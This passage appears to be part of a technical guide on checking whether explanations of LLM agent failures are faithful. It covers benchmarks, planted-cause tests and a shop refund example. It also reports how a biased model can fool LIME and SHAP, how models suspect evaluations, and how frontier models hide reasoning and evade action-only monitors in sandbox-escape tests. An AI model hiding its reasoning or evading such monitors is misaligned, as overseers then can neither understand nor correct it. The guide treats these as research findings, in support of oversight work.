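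The shop can test a few patterns this way on a sample of runs. It could also withhold the notes in a random half of new conversations. Access would then be unrelated to the customer's history or the difficulty of the question, so the column for access would estimate the effect of the notes themselves.

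## Checking whether an explanation is correct

Attribution software always returns numbers, whether or not they reflect what drove the agent. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour, rather than just sounding plausible. The table lists five tests of faithfulness, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judgement | People find the explanation plausible | Influences that nobody would expect |
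| Stability over repeated runs | The scores are not mostly noise | An error that recurs every time |
| Removing high-scoring parts, compared with random parts | The parts matter in the recorded text | Causes that worked through later text |
| Predicting fresh runs | The explanation holds beyond one run | Signs that accompany an action without causing it |
| Recovering a planted cause | The method can find a cause of that kind | Natural causes that are harder to find |

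### Human labels and the Who&When benchmark

Most published tests of agent explanations use human labels, such as those from Qian and colleagues' five annotators. The best-known collection is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, which average 9 steps each, and people designed the teams for the other 58, which average 29. Experts read the record of each run and named one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest error whose correction, in their judgment, would have made the run succeed.

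*Causal Agent Replay* gives about 14% as the best accuracy at naming the faulty step, but that figure dates from 2025 and scores have risen a lot since. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model map which steps used which earlier results, then trace how each suspected error spread. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, present SOAP, which uses the internal state of a small open model. It passes suspicion back from later steps to the ones they drew on, because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, ask several recent models directly which step was at fault.

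| Method and model | Algorithm-built teams | Hand-built teams | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in one prompt, GLM-5.2 | | | 17.9% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | |

Naming the agent is easier. DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1% of runs by hand-built teams. But the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one run would change the score for hand-built teams by 3.6 points.

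GLM-5.2's score of 17.9% may understate its ability, because it may often have found the right place but miscounted the steps. If an answer one step away also counts as correct, its score rises to 46.7%, while DeFA's rises only from 52.7% to 57.1%.

Some of the accuracy on these benchmarks requires no reading at all. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On Who&When's algorithm-built teams, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. On the hand-built teams, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which beats the 8.8% that the benchmark's creators reported as their best result there. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting the gain over the best such rule:

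$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for an action after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%), and the share ranged from 2% for one agent's retail tasks to 87% for another agent's telecom tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. The shop's refund does have a decisive step, because the agent can't take the money back.

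Experts also disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper's conclusion that low scores on earlier benchmarks reflect the benchmarks' design and not the models' ability goes too far. On its own benchmark, which accepts several answers, the best single model scored 0.44 on the hand-built agent teams, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking and random guessing scores 0.13.

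*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a stricter label that combines the place and type of the error. Three annotators labeled 536 failures, and a fourth reviewed their work and chose the final label. All three had matched both parts of the final label in 35% of cases, and none had in 19%.

Labels from models are cheaper than labels from people, but a method may score well against them simply because it makes the same mistakes as the models. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models labelled 1,496 failed runs, and people reviewed only the 384 where no label had a majority.

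### Stability, removal and prediction

The shop can test stability by repeating an attribution with new random orders or new continuations and comparing the rankings. If the note comes first in one run and fifth in the next, the scores are too noisy to use, but even a stable result may be wrong.

A replay should be compared with the recorded run, not only with other replays. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued them with a fixed script in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence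 of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

The removal test deletes the high-scoring parts $H$ from the context and compares the effect with that of deleting random parts $R$ of the same length:

$$G = \underset{R}{\text{average}}\,\log p(a_t \mid c_t \setminus R) - \log p(a_t \mid c_t \setminus H)$$

A positive $G$ means the high-scoring parts affected the action more than random ones did. Matching the length matters because deleting a long passage can disturb the model whatever the passage contains.

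This test favours methods that, like the test itself, delete text from the recorded context. In the refund example, leave-one-out ranks the reasoning above the note. That ranking easily passes the test, even though removing the note from storage would prevent most of the refunds. Horovicz's check of AgentSHAP had a related weakness because it repeated the same removals that had produced the scores.

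Predicting fresh runs is more demanding. The shop writes down what each explanation implies about a change it hasn't tried, then makes the change and counts. Suppose one engineer says that the note led to the refund by way of the reasoning, and another says that the note was irrelevant:

| Change | First engineer predicts | Second engineer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note just before payment | About 88 refunds in 100 | About 88 |
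| Remove the note from storage | Far fewer | About 88 |

Only the second change separates the two explanations, so the shop should choose changes on which they disagree.

Predicting unmodified runs is a weaker test of an explanation because a mere association can pass it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks had placed the attack there. "Service response" would therefore be a good guess for the next attack in the same collection, even if that route were no more dangerous than the others. After adjustment, the odds of success through a service's response were 1.15 times as high as for the other routes, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

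### Planting a cause in the refund agent

In a planted-cause test, the shop creates the influence itself and checks whether each method finds it. *Causal Agent Replay* passed tests of this kind on artificial runs. For the refund agent, the procedure could be:

1. Write 200 simulated conversations about late parcels.
2. In a random half, store the note that customers rated refunds highly. In the other half, store a neutral note of the same length, for example about opening hours.
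3. Run the agent with simulated tools and count the refunds.
4. Apply each attribution method to the runs with the refund note, without telling the analyst which text was planted.

Suppose the agent issues 89 refunds in the 100 conversations with the refund note and 13 in the other 100. The estimated true effect of the note is then 0.76, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.85.

The next table compares the scores of the note and the reasoning, in units of probability. It uses the earlier illustrative probabilities and treats the neutral note as equivalent to no note.

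| Method | Note | Reasoning | Note first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the recorded text | 0.02 | 0.30 | No |
| Shapley values on the recorded text | 0.285 | 0.565 | No |
| Temporal gain | 0.55 | 0.30 | Yes |
| SHAP on a table of the 200 runs | 0.07 | 0.21 | No |
| Redrawing the step | 0.115 | 0.115 | No |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.386 | 0.381 | Barely |
| Re-running without the part | 0.752 | 0.285 | Yes |

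The fourth row may be surprising, because the note was assigned at random. The table of runs has one column for the note and one for whether the agent wrote the line of reasoning. The surrogate model learns that the reasoning predicts refunds, so SHAP gives the reasoning most of the credit, even though the agent usually wrote it because of the note. If the shop leaves out the reasoning column, the note's score rises to about 0.38. An analyst who wants to measure the total effect of something should leave out columns that record its consequences.

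Re-running without the note was certain to pass, because the shop measured the true effect the same way. Temporal gain's success is more informative, but it comes from a single planted note, and a rule that always names the first tool result would also have passed. The shop should also plant causes in other places (an order record, an instruction, a customer's message). It should include some runs with only a neutral note to see how often each method raises a false alarm.

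A method that fails this test can still be useful for another question, as leave-one-out is for the filter just before payment.

### Planted errors are easier to find

The same idea works on a large scale. To build *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed the opening of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue to failure. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which they knew where the error was.

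Methods do much better on these planted cases than on natural failures. DeFA found the step that caused the failure in 80.3% of 300 planted cases and 52.7% of cases in Who&When. Plain prompting with the same model found it in 69.7% of the planted cases and 17.9% of those in Who&When.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with a much simpler method, a linear model trained to rank steps by the words and word fragments they contain. The model found 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of errors in 218 natural failures. Part of the gap arises because the planted runs are shorter, averaging about 6 steps compared with about 27 for the natural ones, and because there were nearly 30 times as many planted runs to learn from. But a model based on word fragments probably couldn't reach 91% unless the planted errors also left some trace in the wording.

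A planted-cause test is therefore better at ruling methods out than at proving they work. If a method can't find a cause the shop planted, the shop has little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

### Two warnings about SHAP and LIME

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a biased model can look harmless. LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. The paper describes a classifier that first predicts whether its input is real or altered. It used race or gender to classify real people and an unrelated feature to classify altered copies, so LIME's explanations pointed to the unrelated feature. The attack was somewhat less reliable against SHAP.

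Later work has made this attack harder. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposed ways to detect such a model and filter out the unrealistic copies. The defence depends on recognising unrealistic data at least as well as the attacker does, so it offers no guarantee.

The problem also affects agents, even when the developer is honest. A context with a deleted message may look odd enough to change the model's behavior. Models can also suspect they are being tested. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The shop can reduce the risk by replacing text with realistic alternatives instead of deleting it, and by checking that its simulated conversations produce about the same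 refund rate as real ones. If they don't, an explanation based on the simulation may not apply to real customers.

The other warning is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues considered methods whose scores are linear and add up to the change from the baseline, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the model can be complicated enough, such scores may be no better than random guessing for predicting what happens when an input changes slightly. For any rule that reads a yes-or-no answer from the scores, they proved that in the worst case

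$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" cases that the rule labels "yes", and specificity is the share of true "no" cases that it labels "no". If a coin toss decided each label, the two would add up to 1 on average.

An input can have the same score in two agents that respond differently when it changes. Suppose two agents decide on refunds using only the number of days a parcel is late. Both issue a refund with probability 0.05 at zero days and 0.90 at ten days, so the delay must score 0.85 in both. The first agent's probability rises steadily, while the second's jumps to 0.95 at two days and then declines slowly. An eleventh day of delay therefore makes a refund more likely with the first agent and less likely with the second.

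The theorem still holds, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone with a specific question can often do better by querying the model directly. The same applies to agents. For example, a score for the order record doesn't show what the agent would do if the parcel were a day later, but the shop can change the date and run the agent again. The theorem also doesn't cast doubt on the result of deleting the note and re-running the agent, because that directly tests what the agent does without the note.

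### The agent's own reasons

At step 3, the refund agent wrote that the parcel was late and that a refund would leave the customer satisfied. This reason may not be the correct explanation, even though it is readable and takes no extra work to get.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates may not apply to current agents, because both models are old and a hint in a quiz is simpler than a note in an agent's memory.

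Newer models may reveal less in their visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so it is still worth recording and reading.

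Asking a model to explain a run afterwards has similar limits. Zheng and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 7B, read failed runs of agent teams built by an algorithm. Its written answers named the step where the run went wrong in 11% to 14% of cases, depending on the prompt, whereas a simple classifier trained on its internal state reached 47.6%. They say the model knows the answer but doesn't state it. That may overstate the result, because the classifier learned from labelled steps that the model wasn't given.

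Attribution can test an agent's stated reason in two ways. The first is to change what the reason mentions and see whether the decision changes. The shop did this by replacing the order record with one for a parcel that arrived on time. That made a refund unlikely, so lateness did matter, as the agent wrote.

The second is to change something that the reason leaves out. The re-runs without the note did this and removed most of the refunds, so the agent's reason is true but incomplete. The shop can also estimate how often this happens. If the note raises the refund rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, at least a share $p_1 - p_0$ of all runs end in a refund that would not have happened without it. If the reasoning mentions the note in a share $m$ of runs, then

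$$\text{share of runs with an omitted cause} \ge (p_1 - p_0) - m$$

The note changes the refund rate by about 75 percentage points, so it decides the outcome in at least about 75 of 100 runs. If the agent mentions the note in 20 runs, it leaves out a decisive influence in at least 55.

Text that poorly explains an action can still be a cause of it, as the line of reasoning was for the refund. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool result and change of state that followed, and pointing out any mismatch. This would catch an agent that wrote "I will check the courier's page" and then didn't, but it wouldn't reveal the note.

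### What to hand over with an explanation

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation come as a Minimal Explanation Packet with three parts: the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and checks of its reliability. For an airline agent, they suggest a trace that links reasoning to actions, the request and tool results, and checks by rubrics and replays. For the refund, the packet could contain:

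| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The stored note raised the refund rate from about 13 to 89 in 100. The agent's reasoning mentioned only the late parcel. Removing the note just before payment would change little. |
| Evidence and context | The exact context at each step, the note as it read that day, the order record, the tool descriptions, the model version and the sampling settings. Also the parts that were scored, what replaced them and which text was held fixed. |
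| Checks | How often unchanged replays matched the recorded run. The counts and interval from the runs with a neutral note. The planted-cause results, including the methods that failed. Any tool results that were simulated. |

The checks Chaduvula and colleagues suggest for agents are too weak to support a claim about causes. A rubric can confirm that the agent took an unrequested action, and a replay can confirm that it tends to do so again, but neither shows that the note caused the action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter rule. Anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should run the agent from the same state with that thing changed, or use a method validated on such runs. They should also report how closely the restored state reproduces the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that make such changes, but none that reports this.

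Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test such a packet on users, so it isn't known whether it helps people debug agents. The closest result in the work on Who&When comes from Deng and colleagues, who fed DeFA's diagnoses to a program that rewrites an agent's instructions. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual feedback.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and InterpretML on a dataset with planted problems, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The shop could run a similar test by giving half its engineers the packet and the other half only the record, then comparing how many in each group find the note and how many confidently blame something else.
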